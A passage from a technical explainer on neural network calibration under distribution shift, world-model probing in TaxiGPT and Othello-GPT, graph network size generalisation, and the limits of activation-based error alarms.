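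Longer continuations give the model more chances to fail, which could explain part of this drop but not all of it. The median continuation had 83 turns when destinations were 31 to 45 turns away and 85 turns when they were at least 61 turns away, yet the score fell from 0.700 to 0.167.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the random-walk model has an accurate but unreliable map. The tests by Vafa and colleagues still correctly indicated that good next-turn predictions would not carry over to long rides and detours, but they cannot identify the cause of this unreliability.

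More training may reduce the problem. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models on the same random walks for six passes instead of one. They also trained some of these models to predict their own next internal state, a method called NextLat. NextLat raised the share of valid rides under detours from 85% to 95%, and the reconstructed map had only a few errors, mostly local.

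Beckmann and colleagues found that, in the stress test, a wrong intersection ranked first at 0.56% of steps in the ordinary version of the smaller model and 0.24% in the version with NextLat, compared with 1.52% in TaxiGPT. The smaller models were also trained for longer, so the comparison with TaxiGPT does not show which difference helped.

### Why many location errors do no harm

TaxiGPT often has the wrong location but still makes a legal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. The team calls this similarity affordance packing, where an affordance is an action that a situation allows. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns, and 91% of the directions were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's.

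When the model confuses two intersections with similar directions, the turn it chooses is likely to be legal at both. In a typical harmless slip, the cosine between the true and wrong directions was 0.65, and the two intersections had the same legal turns. In a typical fatal slip, the cosine was 0.38, and the overlap in legal turns was 0.33.

The model can also recover from a slip, and in 67.8% of cases it had the right location again within five turns. It works out its current location from a record of recent positions, so one wrong entry need not ruin the next. The older positions in the record seem to be important for recovery. The team selected 400 slips from which the model recovered on the next turn, then erased all but the last three positions. With the older positions erased, the model recovered in only 43.5% of these cases. After the same erasure, it found the right location in 74%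 of comparable states where no slip had occurred.

Affordance packing resembles the grouping that Vafa and colleagues reported in 2025, which they interpreted as a sign that a model has learned which moves are legal instead of learning the state. In TaxiGPT, however, affordance packing exists alongside a detailed map. When Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller model through training, it learned the legal turns first and only later to tell individual intersections apart. Grouping by legal moves therefore does not show, by itself, that a model lacks a world representation.

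Even a perfect detector of wrong locations would raise false alarms on harmless slips, which lead to no illegal turn, and it would miss every silent slip. A monitor that only checks whether turns are legal, by contrast, can't detect a wrong location until it leads to an illegal turn.

### What a monitor could see

Identifying the most active intersection does not show whether it is the right one. In this experiment, the researchers could find the true location by following the turns on a street map. But anyone with that map can check whether a turn is legal without reading the model's activations, so an internal monitor is useful only if it works without knowing the true location.

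The table compares the signals on this point. All the internal signals need labelled examples for setup, but some can then run without them.

| Signal | Needs the true location while running? | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Yes | Weak before many illegal turns |
| Wrong intersection on top | Yes | At least 53.4% of illegal turns in the stress test |
| Noise across a fixed set of intersections | No | Median of 91 in give-up cases, 56 in harmless slips |
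| How unlikely the route so far is | No | Less likely routes have weaker writes |
| Whether the turn is legal at the top intersection | No | Should catch silent slips, but untested |
| Give-up feature | No | Active in 16.2% of illegal turns, by definition of that category |
| At-goal feature | No | Separates most right and wrong stops |

Noise and route probability are easy to measure, but Beckmann and colleagues do not report how well either separates legal from illegal turns. Noise rises as a ride gets longer, so an alarm based on noise might mainly detect long rides. A fair test would compare illegal and legal turns at the same stage of a ride.

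Any such alarm should also beat a simple rule that flags positions at least 60 turns into a ride and at least 20 turns from the goal. In the stress test, this rule would have caught 57.4% of illegal turns while flagging 5.4% of positions. The rule needs an estimate of the remaining distance, which a monitor could get from a map and the model's estimate of its location. However, that location estimate is least reliable in the positions the rule is meant to flag.

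Checking whether the turn is legal at the top intersection seems the most promising way to detect silent slips. In these cases the top intersection is the true one and the turn is illegal there, so the answer contradicts the model's own record of the position. The monitor could get the legal turns from the intersection's direction, which usually encodes them correctly. This check could miss a fatal slip, because the turn may be legal at the wrong intersection. Beckmann and colleagues did not test the check as an alarm.

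A chess study gives some idea of how well it might work. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, trained 24 transformers on chess games and used linear probes to read the board from the last layer. An opponent then chose legal moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. For the models trained on the largest datasets, 81–98% of the illegal moves they then made were also illegal on the probe's board, so a monitor comparing each move with that board would have flagged them. For one model trained on 500,000 games, the figure was 42.5%. Balogh and Jelasity do not report how often such a check would reject legal moves.

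The reason for the mismatch seems to differ between chess and TaxiGPT. In chess, changes to the last layer that would improve the probe's board were almost unrelated to changes that would improve the predicted move. Training a model to represent the board accurately also did little to prevent illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board they read had no causal role in most of the models. Their conclusion applies only to the last layer, so a model could still use a board earlier in its computation. In TaxiGPT, location readings from the averaged directions were most accurate at layer 18 and became less accurate in later layers.

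### Stopping in the wrong place

TaxiGPT's errors about when to end a ride are the clearest example of a failure that doesn't show in the model's confidence but can be detected inside the model. At each step, the model assigns a probability to the end marker. To test whether it also represents arrival, Beckmann and colleagues took 1,500 states from training rides and gave each one two destinations, the taxi's current intersection and one at least 15 turns away. They derived an at-goal feature at layer 20 from the difference in activations. This feature perfectly distinguished arrival from non-arrival on the held-out half of the pairs.

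They then applied the same feature and threshold to 3,000 new rides that started 28 to 45 turns from their goals, leaving out those that ended in an illegal turn.

| How the ride ended | Rides | Average probability of stopping | At-goal feature active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the goal | 2,411 | 0.80 | 93% |
| Stopped elsewhere or reached the length limit | 383 | 0.89 | 13% |

On average, the model assigned a higher probability to stopping when it was in the wrong place than when it was in the right one. An alarm that fires when the stopping probability is low would therefore detect these errors poorly. The averages are not enough to calculate the alarm's exact AUROC, because they do not show how much the probabilities in the two cases overlap.

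An alarm that fires when the at-goal feature is inactive would catch 87% of the failures, or about 333 of 383. It would also fire on 7% of the correct stops, or about 169, so about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. The AUROC of a yes-or-no signal is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of correct stops accepted. Here those shares are 87% and 93%, which gives an AUROC of 0.90.

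Confidence doesn't show why the model stopped, because at least two features raise the probability of stopping. One is the at-goal feature. The other is the give-up feature, which becomes active late in a ride when the goal is still far away. Their directions are almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.094, so they are easy to tell apart inside the model, but the output combines them into one probability.

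The result has two limits. The second group mixes rides that stopped in the wrong place with rides that the team cut off after 128 turns, so the figures for wrong stops alone may differ. The median length in this group was 99 turns, close to the longest rides in training, so an alarm based only on ride length might catch many of the same failures. Beckmann and colleagues do not compare the two.

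## Checking whether confidence falls when accuracy does

On average, TaxiGPT gave stopping a higher probability when it stopped in the wrong place than when it had reached its goal. Nobody can assume, then, that confidence will fall when a network starts to fail. A tester can measure whether it does in four steps:

1. Sort the test inputs into groups by size or by strength of the shift, such as 9×9 mazes, 19×19 mazes and so on.
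2. In each group, calculate accuracy, average confidence, ECE, and the AUROC of confidence as a way of ranking errors above correct answers.
3. Fit any correction to the confidence on held-out inputs of training size, freeze it, and calculate the four numbers again.
4. Plot the results against size, with one point per group, for several training runs.

Pooling the groups would inflate the AUROC, as it did in the earlier example of 100 small and 100 large inputs. The AUROC within a group can be computed only if the group has both right and wrong answers. It is mostly noise if the group has two or three errors, so the plot should also show each group's number of errors.

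A network that labels every cell of a maze produces thousands of probabilities, and the tester has to combine them into one confidence. Multiplying them gives larger mazes lower confidence, even when the network is equally sure of each cell. If every cell has a probability of 99.9%, the product is 92% for a 9×9 maze and 0.006% for a 99×99 maze, yet DT-Net solves both. If the tester averages them instead, a few uncertain cells among thousands of certain ones barely change the result. The lowest probability on the predicted path may work better. It also tends to fall as paths get longer, which is another reason to compare confidence only between mazes of the same size.

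### Temperature scaling

The last layer of a classifier gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities, just as it turns attention scores into weights. Temperature scaling adjusts the temperature T, which is normally 1. With two possible answers, confidence depends only on the gap g between the logits:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence using a number T, chosen to make the correct answers to held-out examples most probable, as described in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). Confidence falls when T is above 1 and rises when it is below 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes temperature scaling as the simplest and fastest of the corrections it tested, and often the most effective.

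Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same T, so the highest logit stays the highest and accuracy doesn't change. With two possible answers, the AUROC doesn't change either, because the gap between the logits changes by the same factor for every input, so their order by confidence stays the same. Temperature scaling can therefore improve the ECE without making errors easier to detect.

Suppose a network's logit gap is 4 on every input, which gives 98% confidence, and 90% of its answers are right at training size. A temperature of 1.82 lowers confidence to 90%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. On larger inputs the gap is still 4, but only 60% of the answers are right. The corrected confidence remains 90%, so the ECE is 0.30. Matching confidence to accuracy would take a temperature of 9.9, and finding that value requires labelled answers for the larger inputs. A tester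 who fits the temperature on those inputs is therefore evaluating the network with a correction that nobody will have in real use.

The same problem occurs with satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted a temperature on clear images and applied it to images with added cloud. At a middle level of cloud, one model's ECE was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after.

### Two ways to extrapolate

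There are theoretical reasons to expect confidence to rise on strange inputs, and others to expect it to fall.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a reason to expect confidence to rise. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network built from such units is linear except where a unit switches on or off. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it away from the origin in a straight line. Beyond some point no unit switches any more, and the network is linear from there on. Each logit then changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the top two grows linearly with distance.

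| Logit gap | Confidence with two answers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.99995 |

Hein and colleagues prove that confidence approaches 1 along almost every such line. Temperature scaling only makes this happen farther out. With T = 5, a gap of 10 gives the same confidence as a gap of 2 without scaling, but confidence reaches 0.99995 again for an input roughly five times as far away.

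The theorem has three conditions. The network must be piecewise linear, which includes convolutional and residual networks with ReLU units. No two logits may have the same slope in the outermost regions, which is almost always true. And the inputs must be able to grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. It doesn't directly apply to mazes either, because a larger maze has more cells but no cell with a larger value. It also doesn't cover transformers such as Othello-GPT, because softmax attention is not piecewise linear.

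Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite tendency. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions usually drifted toward one constant answer. It was close to the answer that would minimise the average training loss if the network could not see the input at all:

f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ loss(f, y_i)

For a classifier, the constant answer is the share of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, the network would drift toward predicting 10% for each. The team measured how different each test set was by training a small classifier to tell it from the training set. They then measured how far the network's predictions were from the constant answer. Across eight image and text datasets, the predictions were generally closer to the constant answer when the test set was easier to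 tell from the training set.

Kang and colleagues' explanation is that the weights of a trained network respond strongly to only a few directions in its activations. Unfamiliar inputs have more of their activity outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the fixed numbers each layer adds whatever the input is. In networks trained on two image datasets, they set the activations near the end of the network to zero, and the output was close to the constant answer.

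The two results are compatible. Kang and colleagues base their theory on ReLU networks without biases, in which doubling the input doubles the output. Confidence therefore rises when an input gets longer in a familiar direction, but it can fall when an input of ordinary length points in an unfamiliar one. A tester could see which effect dominates by plotting the length of the last layer's activations against input size.

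A network that reverts to the constant answer may still look confident. If 85% of the cells in the training mazes are off the path, the constant answer is "off the path" with 85% confidence. The drift toward the constant answer did not occur on adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to fool the network, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when it will occur.

Designers can choose a training goal that makes the constant answer safe. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each action: 1 for naming the right class out of ten, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Guessing a class without seeing the image has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant policy is to decline. As the shift grew, this network declined more often. An ordinary classifier almost never declined, because declining was never the correct label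 in its training data.

### Calibration under shift since 2019

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the benchmark that later work builds on. They trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. They also tested text classifiers and a model that predicts clicks on advertisements. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the test data differed more from the training data, whatever the method. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to the shifted data.

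Temperature scaling kept the ECE low under weak distortion, but the ECE rose steeply as the distortion increased. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes) than the uncorrected model.

The best method overall was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original under medium or strong shift, so the benefit did not come from size alone. Ensembles likely help because the networks agree on familiar inputs, where the training data constrains them, but disagree on unfamiliar ones, which lowers the average confidence.

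The benchmark also shows that confidence does not always fall as inputs become less familiar. Most methods made confident but wrong predictions when a network trained on handwritten digits received images from an unrelated dataset. On text, however, most methods were least confident about completely unrelated passages, as Kang and colleagues would predict.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that corrections fitted after training still improve newer models' calibration on ordinary images and mild distortions. Under severe shift, the same corrections can make calibration worse, and they did so even on ImageNet-V2, which is only a moderate shift. After correction, the newer models still had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than older ones, even under severe shift.

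Models can also be underconfident. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes large pretrained models whose raw predictions are nearly uniform. Its method sets their temperature by matching their predictions on unlabelled test inputs to those of a second model. According to the paper, the second model tends to become somewhat overconfident under shift, so the corrected model may become overconfident too.

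*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) chooses a temperature for each input by ranking its confidence against that of the other inputs. The method should tolerate a shift that raises or lowers all confidences together, if their order stays roughly the same. If the shift scrambles the order, the ranks give the method little useful information. Another approach is to change how the model is trained. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) takes this approach, and on distorted images its method had a lower ECE than most of its rivals at every strength of distortion.

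### Why a larger graph can look unfamiliar

Distortions change how an image looks, while the maze and taxi problems involve a change in size or structure. Tests on graphs are closer to those two problems. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds or rooms joined by passages.

A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers and updates it by message passing. In each layer, every node adds up its neighbours' numbers and combines the sum with its own:

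h_v(t) = σ(W₂ h_v(t−1) + W₁ Σ h_u(t−1) + b)

Here h_v(t) holds the numbers for node v after layer t, the sum runs over v's neighbours u, and σ is a function such as ReLU. The network learns W₁, W₂ and b, and uses the same values at every node, so it can process a graph of any size. After d layers, a node has received information from nodes up to d steps away.

Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021) argue in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* that a graph neural network can still fail on larger graphs if their nodes' neighbourhoods differ from those in the training graphs. They use the term d-pattern for the information about a node's surroundings that a d-layer network can use. If all nodes start with the same numbers, a node's 1-pattern is its number of neighbours (its degree), and its 2-pattern is its own degree and its neighbours' degrees. Two nodes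 with the same d-pattern always get the same output from a d-layer network.

They also prove the converse, that with two more layers, some network can produce any chosen output for each d-pattern, independently of the others. Training on small graphs therefore doesn't constrain the output for unseen patterns. For example, the correct way to count edges is to add up all the degrees and halve the total. If no training node has more than 20 neighbours, a network could use the right degree for nodes with up to 20 neighbours and a million for any node with more, and still count the edges correctly in every training graph.

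Yehudai and colleagues consider whole-graph tasks that predict a number and that a graph network can solve. They prove that if every large graph contains an unseen pattern, then for any such task there is a network that solves the small graphs perfectly and can be wrong by any amount on the large ones. Because a logit is also a number, the same construction would allow a network to predict a wrong class with confidence arbitrarily close to 1. The theorem shows only that such networks exist, so experiments are needed to determine whether training finds them.

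Yehudai and colleagues trained networks on random graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, in which each possible edge appears with probability p = 0.3, so each node has 12 to 15 neighbours on average. On larger graphs with the same p, nodes have more neighbours, and the error grew. When the team lowered p to keep the average number of neighbours constant, the networks did much better on the larger graphs, so the number of nodes alone did much less harm than the change in neighbourhoods. With 100 nodes, the error was lowest at p = 0.15, which gives about 15 neighbours, close to the training value.

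The connection is weaker on real data. For each of seven datasets, the team trained on the smaller half of the graphs and tested on the largest 10%. The second column below shows how much the patterns differ between small and large graphs, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

| Dataset | Difference in patterns | Accuracy, small graphs | Accuracy, large graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer (social) | 1.00 | 56.5% | 41.1% |
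| Twitch (social) | 1.00 | 69.7% | 60.5% |
| IMDB (social) | 0.99 | 63.2% | 55.9% |
| Proteins | 0.48 | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 0.16 | 75.5% | 65.9% |
| NCI109 (molecules) | 0.16 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| D&D (proteins) | 0.15 | 71.1% | 76.3% |

Accuracy fell on all three social datasets. But NCI1 and D&D have almost the same difference in patterns, and accuracy fell by about 10 points on one and rose by 5 on the other. A warning based on unfamiliar neighbourhoods would therefore often misidentify which answers to distrust.

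Confidence can also rise with size when every neighbourhood is familiar. To classify a whole graph, many networks add up the final values of all the nodes and pass the total to a small ReLU classifier. If k separate copies of one graph are treated as a single graph, the node values don't change, so the total is exactly k times the original. Here k scales the classifier's input as α does in Hein and colleagues' theorem, so confidence will almost always approach 1 as k grows. A network that averages the nodes would give the same answer with the same confidence for every k. The example is artificial, but a tester can build it in minutes from any test graph to see how size alone affects confidence.

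### Local and global tasks

In *GraphUniverse*, Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025) compared a task that depends on neighbourhoods with one that depends on the whole graph. Their generator produces families of graphs with the same kinds of community and sets average degree separately from the number of nodes. They trained a range of neural networks on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of 250 to 400 and 550 to 700 nodes.

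In the local task, where the network assigns each node to its community, accuracy fell by only about 2% on the larger graphs. This small drop would follow from Yehudai and colleagues' argument if the neighbourhoods stayed similar.

The global task is to count the triangles in a graph. Only three designs learned it at the training sizes. Two of these, GPS and Neural Sheaf Diffusion, remained accurate on larger graphs, although Neural Sheaf Diffusion ran out of memory on the largest. The third, a message-passing network called GIN, failed on the larger graphs.

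One possible reason is that GIN learned to estimate the number of triangles from other features, such as node degrees. Message passing alone generally cannot detect whether a node belongs to a triangle, but at a fixed graph size, degrees are a good predictor of the number of triangles. In a purely random graph with average degree d, the expected total is about d³/6, regardless of the number of nodes. A network that learned a typical number of triangles per node and summed it over all nodes would therefore overcount on a larger graph. Van Langendonck and colleagues do not test this explanation.

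A network that counts triangles would fail silently because it outputs a number without a probability, so it has no confidence score that could fall. One remedy is to train the network to predict a range as well as a value. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, networks trained this way predicted wider ranges as the inputs differed more from the training data.

### Networks that start out underconfident

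Image classifiers are often overconfident on ordinary data, but graph networks tend to be underconfident. In *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained two common graph network designs to classify the nodes of seven graphs, mostly of scientific papers, authors or products. The models were right more often than their confidence implied on six of the graphs and were well calibrated on the seventh, a graph of physics authors.

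The expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is misleading under shift. Suppose a network choosing between two answers is right 90% of the time at training size but always reports 70% confidence. On larger graphs, its accuracy falls to 70% and its confidence stays the same, so the ECE improves from 20 percentage points to zero even though confidence didn't fall with accuracy. A temperature of 0.39, fitted at training size, raises confidence to 90% at every size. The ECE is then zero at training size and 20 points on larger graphs.

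| Graphs | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Confidence after scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training size | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 90% | 0 |
| Larger | 70% | 70% | 0 | 90% | 0.20 |

Without the correction, the ECE falls from 0.20 to zero while the network gets worse without warning. Someone who plotted only the ECE would conclude that the network handles larger graphs better. With the correction, the network becomes overconfident where it fails.

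A single temperature is also too crude for many graphs. Hsu and colleagues found that calibration was usually better for nodes close to the labelled training nodes, and for nodes with the same predicted class as their neighbours. Their method learns a separate temperature for each node from its surroundings. It gave the lowest ECE in most of their tests, but those tests used ordinary data. A temperature that depends on the neighbourhood could go wrong when neighbourhoods change.

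### Anchoring as a substitute for an ensemble

The most direct test of confidence on larger graphs comes from Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*. Their method, G-ΔUQ, tries to get the benefit of an ensemble from one network. It works by anchoring, which means describing each input relative to a randomly chosen reference, or anchor:

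1. During training, draw an anchor c for each input x and give the network the pair [x − c, c]. The pair contains the same information as x, but in a different form each time.
2. At test time, run the network on the same input with several anchors, ten in most of the experiments.
3. Take the average prediction μ and the standard deviation σ across the anchors, and report μ(1 − σ).

If the ten runs give a class an average probability of 0.80, the reported value is 0.76 when the standard deviation is 0.05 and 0.56 when it is 0.30. The hope is that the anchors make little difference on familiar inputs, where training taught the network to give the same answer each time, and more on unfamiliar ones.

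Graphs with different numbers of nodes cannot be subtracted from one another, so Trivedi and colleagues apply the anchor to the features of individual nodes, to a hidden layer, or to the single vector that summarises the whole graph just before the final classifier. The last option works for graphs of any size and can be added to a trained network by retraining only its classifier.

The size test used the smallest 50% of graphs in three of the molecular and protein datasets above for training and the largest 10% for testing, with three network designs and ten training runs. In every combination, some anchored version had the best accuracy and the best ECE on the largest graphs, but the best layer for the anchor varied. This result is weaker than a win by one version chosen in advance, because a user without labelled large graphs could not tell which version to pick.

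An earlier version of the paper, Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2023), also included D&D and found the largest improvement there, with the anchor at the last layer. The paper describes D&D as the most severe size shift of the four. In Yehudai and colleagues' test, however, accuracy on D&D was higher for large graphs than for small ones, so a severe size shift does not necessarily reduce accuracy much.

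The 2024 version gives detailed figures for other shifts in which the inputs change but the rule for labelling them does not.

| What changes | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, anchored | ECE, ordinary | ECE, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of nodes in a citation network | 47.0% | 51.8% | 0.348 | 0.141 |
| Colour of digits turned into graphs | 34.8% | 35.5% | 0.551 | 0.423 |
| Base structure of artificial graphs | 69.1% | 68.9% | 0.329 | 0.342 |
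| Length of sentences turned into graphs | 82.6% | 82.8% | 0.159 | 0.154 |

Anchoring helped most when node degrees changed, the kind of change that Yehudai and colleagues blame for failures on large graphs. The change in sentence length is the closest to a change in size, and anchoring's improvement there was 0.005, far smaller than the variation between training runs.

Corrections fitted on ordinary data had mixed effects. On the citation network, one correction cut the ordinary network's ECE from 0.348 to 0.158, or to 0.098 when combined with anchoring. On the sentences, ECE rose from 0.159 to 0.287 with a variant of temperature scaling. This variant cannot change which class ranks first, so it should not affect accuracy, yet the reported accuracy was 79.4% with it and 82.6% without it. The results with and without the variant probably come from different trained networks, so the correction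 may not explain the whole increase in ECE.

In a further experiment, Trivedi and colleagues increased the shift step by step. They turned images of digits into graphs of small patches, trained models on upright digits and tested them on rotated ones. The table gives the ECE for one message-passing design.

| Network | 10° | 25° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.245 |
| Ensemble | 0.038 | 0.084 | 0.185 |
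| Anchored | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.162 |
| Ensemble of anchored networks | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.114 |

One anchored network did better than an ordinary ensemble at every angle, but its ECE still rose more than fivefold between 10° and 40°. GPS, a more powerful graph transformer, was better calibrated than the ordinary message-passing network at 10° but worse at 40°, where its ECE was 0.273. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Uncertainty Quantification on Graph Learning* that more data or a larger model alone cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from a shift.

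The size experiments measure accuracy and ECE, but not how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on the largest graphs, so they don't show whether a user could tell which answers to reject.

Trivedi and colleagues tested whether low confidence identifies shifted graphs, an easier task than identifying errors. For the sentences of a different length, the AUROC was 0.345 for the ordinary network and 0.351 for the anchored one. Both are well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the networks tended to be more confident on the shifted sentences than on the ordinary ones, and a low-confidence alarm would have flagged mainly the ordinary ones.

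## Building an alarm from internal activations and setting its threshold

When confidence predicts errors poorly, a monitor can use the network's activations instead. Cao and colleagues tried this on Othello-GPT, where a program that implements the game's rules can check every alarm. They looked for signs of an illegal move in the activations after the sixth of the model's eight layers.

### Three ways to break the rules

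A move in Othello can be illegal for three reasons:

- The square already holds a disc.
- The square is empty, but a disc there would not trap any of the opponent's discs.
- The move would be legal for the opponent, but it isn't the opponent's turn.

The team made labelled examples by replacing one move in each legal game with an illegal one. The two versions shared all earlier moves, so a classifier could not succeed just by recognising the stage of the game. A linear probe trained on the activations at that move separated legal from illegal moves in new games with an AUROC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 89%. As a control, the team used the probe's score to compare two legal moves from the same position, and the AUROC was 0.49, about what guessing would give.

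A second probe also predicted which rule was broken, and it was right 78% of the time. It was least accurate on the rule about occupied squares, although that rule is the easiest for a person to check.

### A score based on the distance between activations

The probe needs examples of illegal moves. Cao and colleagues also built a score that needs only legal games. Let z_t be the activations at move t. The step length is the distance from the previous move's activations:

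d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖₂

Typical step lengths change during a game, so the team compared each one with the average μ_t and standard deviation σ_t for that move number in legal games:

g_t = −(d_t − μ_t) / σ_t

The minus sign gives a high value to a step that is shorter than usual. The final score compares the four steps starting at move t with the four before it:

S_t = √2 × [(g_t + g_{t+1} + g_{t+2} + g_{t+3})/4 − (g_{t−4} + g_{t−3} + g_{t−2} + g_{t−1})/4]

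If the earlier steps have average length and the next four are each half a standard deviation shorter than average, the score is 0.71. This is above the published threshold of 0.618, so it would trigger an alarm.

The score for move t includes g_{t+3}, so a monitor can't calculate it until three more moves have been played. The monitor could flag suspicious moves in a finished game but couldn't prevent them during play. The window also leaves out the beginning and end of the game, so only moves 6 to 55 get a score.

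The AUROC was 0.68 for illegal moves overall, 0.76 for moves to empty squares that trap nothing and 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. The team then measured step lengths in the features of eight kinds of sparse autoencoder. The best kind raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75. The team chose it on the same 500 games used to calculate this figure, so 0.75 is probably slightly too high.

They also tried two other signals, the overall size of the activations and the angle between successive steps. The angle's AUROC never exceeded 0.57. The size worked better in some cases, but illegal moves went with larger values in some sets of features and smaller values in others. Someone without labelled errors would not know whether large or small values should trigger the alarm.

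### How many alarms would be real

At a threshold of 0.618, the alarm catches 65.8% of illegal moves and passes 68.3% of legal ones. Cao and colleagues chose this threshold to maximise the average of the two figures, which amounts to assuming that half of all moves are illegal.

Illegal moves are much rarer when the model plays by itself. The team had it generate 1,000 games by sampling from its predicted probabilities, and 11.5% of them contained an illegal move. At 58 sampled moves per game, that is about one illegal move in 500. As an illustration, the table applies the published detection rates to 100,000 moves.

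| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves | 132 | 68 | 200 |
| Legal moves | 31,637 | 68,163 | 99,800 |

Only about 0.4% of the alarms would be real, and a legal game with 50 scored moves would set off about 16 false ones. In general, if a fraction q of moves are errors, and the alarm fires on a fraction c of errors and a fraction f of correct moves, then

share of alarms that are real = qc / (qc + (1 − q)f)

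The result depends on how the model chooses its moves. If it always plays its top choice, its error rate is the 0.01% that Li and colleagues measured in the original Othello study, and only one alarm in about 4,800 would be real. The supervised probe would do better, but if it were right on 89% of both legal and illegal moves and the model made one error in 500 moves, still only 1.6% of its alarms would be real.

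A stricter threshold helps less than one might hope. Suppose the scores of legal and illegal moves follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the published rates. Stricter thresholds would then give these results:

| False-alarm rate per legal move | False alarms per legal game | Illegal moves caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.7% (published) | 16 | 65.8% | 0.4% |
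| 5% | 2.5 | 22% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 7% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 1.4% | 2.7% |

When the alarm fires less often, it is mostly because it misses nearly all illegal moves. For half of its alarms to be correct, it would have to keep catching 65.8% of illegal moves while firing on only 0.13% of legal ones.

### Inserted moves and the model's own mistakes

Even these figures may be too favourable, because the detection rates come from illegal moves that the experimenters inserted. Othello-GPT would have given most of those moves a low probability, so the activations may have changed because the moves were unexpected.

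If the model represents the board incorrectly, however, it can produce an illegal move that would be legal on the board it represents. The move is then consistent with that board, and its activations may look normal. Inserted moves more closely resemble unlucky random draws, which made up only 6% of TaxiGPT's illegal turns in the stress test, while at least 53% came from a wrong location.

The model's own illegal moves also come later than the ones the team inserted, which fell between moves 10 and 34. The analysis covered 56 positions in each of the 1,000 generated games and dropped a game after its first illegal move. It kept 54,766 of the 56,000 positions, so the 115 games with an illegal move lost at most 11 positions each on average. The first illegal move in these games therefore came, on average, at about move 45 or later, and some would fall after move 55, where the score is not available.

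After inserting an illegal move, the team replayed the rest of the original game, whose moves belonged to a different board. The score therefore includes three moves that may no longer make sense, whereas after its own mistake the model would choose moves that fit the board it represents. The AUROC is still a fair comparison within the experiment, because the moves replayed after the legal replacements were mismatched in the same way.

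In a separate analysis, Cao and colleagues let the model continue from inserted moves and measured how far its activations drifted from those in the original game. More than eight moves later, illegal and legal replacements had caused almost the same drift. Cao and colleagues do not report how well the score works on these continuations.

### Measuring how unusual an input is

When errors are too rare or too hard to collect, a monitor can look for unusual inputs, which takes only normal examples to build. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) do this for language models with a sparse autoencoder. They expect unusual text to produce activations that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, or that take more features, and rarer ones, to describe.

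Let x be the model's activations for one token, z the autoencoder's features and Dz its reconstruction of x. The energy score is

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

The first term is the reconstruction error divided by its median s on the training data. In the second term, z_i is the strength of feature i and p_i is how often that feature was active in training. A feature with a strength of 1 adds 6.9 if it was active 0.1% of the time, adds 4.6 if it was active 1% of the time, adds nothing if it was active half the time, and subtracts 2.2 if it was active 90% of the time.

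To test the score, Suresh and colleagues trained a small model on simple, correctly spelled children's stories. The model read text one character at a time, so a misspelling could not change how the text was split into tokens. They misspelled a growing share of the words by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key or changing capitals. When every word was misspelled, the stories activated nearly 30% more features than the clean versions. The average energy score rose from 527.9 for clean stories to 568.7 when half the words were misspelled.

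They also measured how misspelled questions affected larger models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects.

| Model | No misspellings | 5% of words | 75% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% | – |
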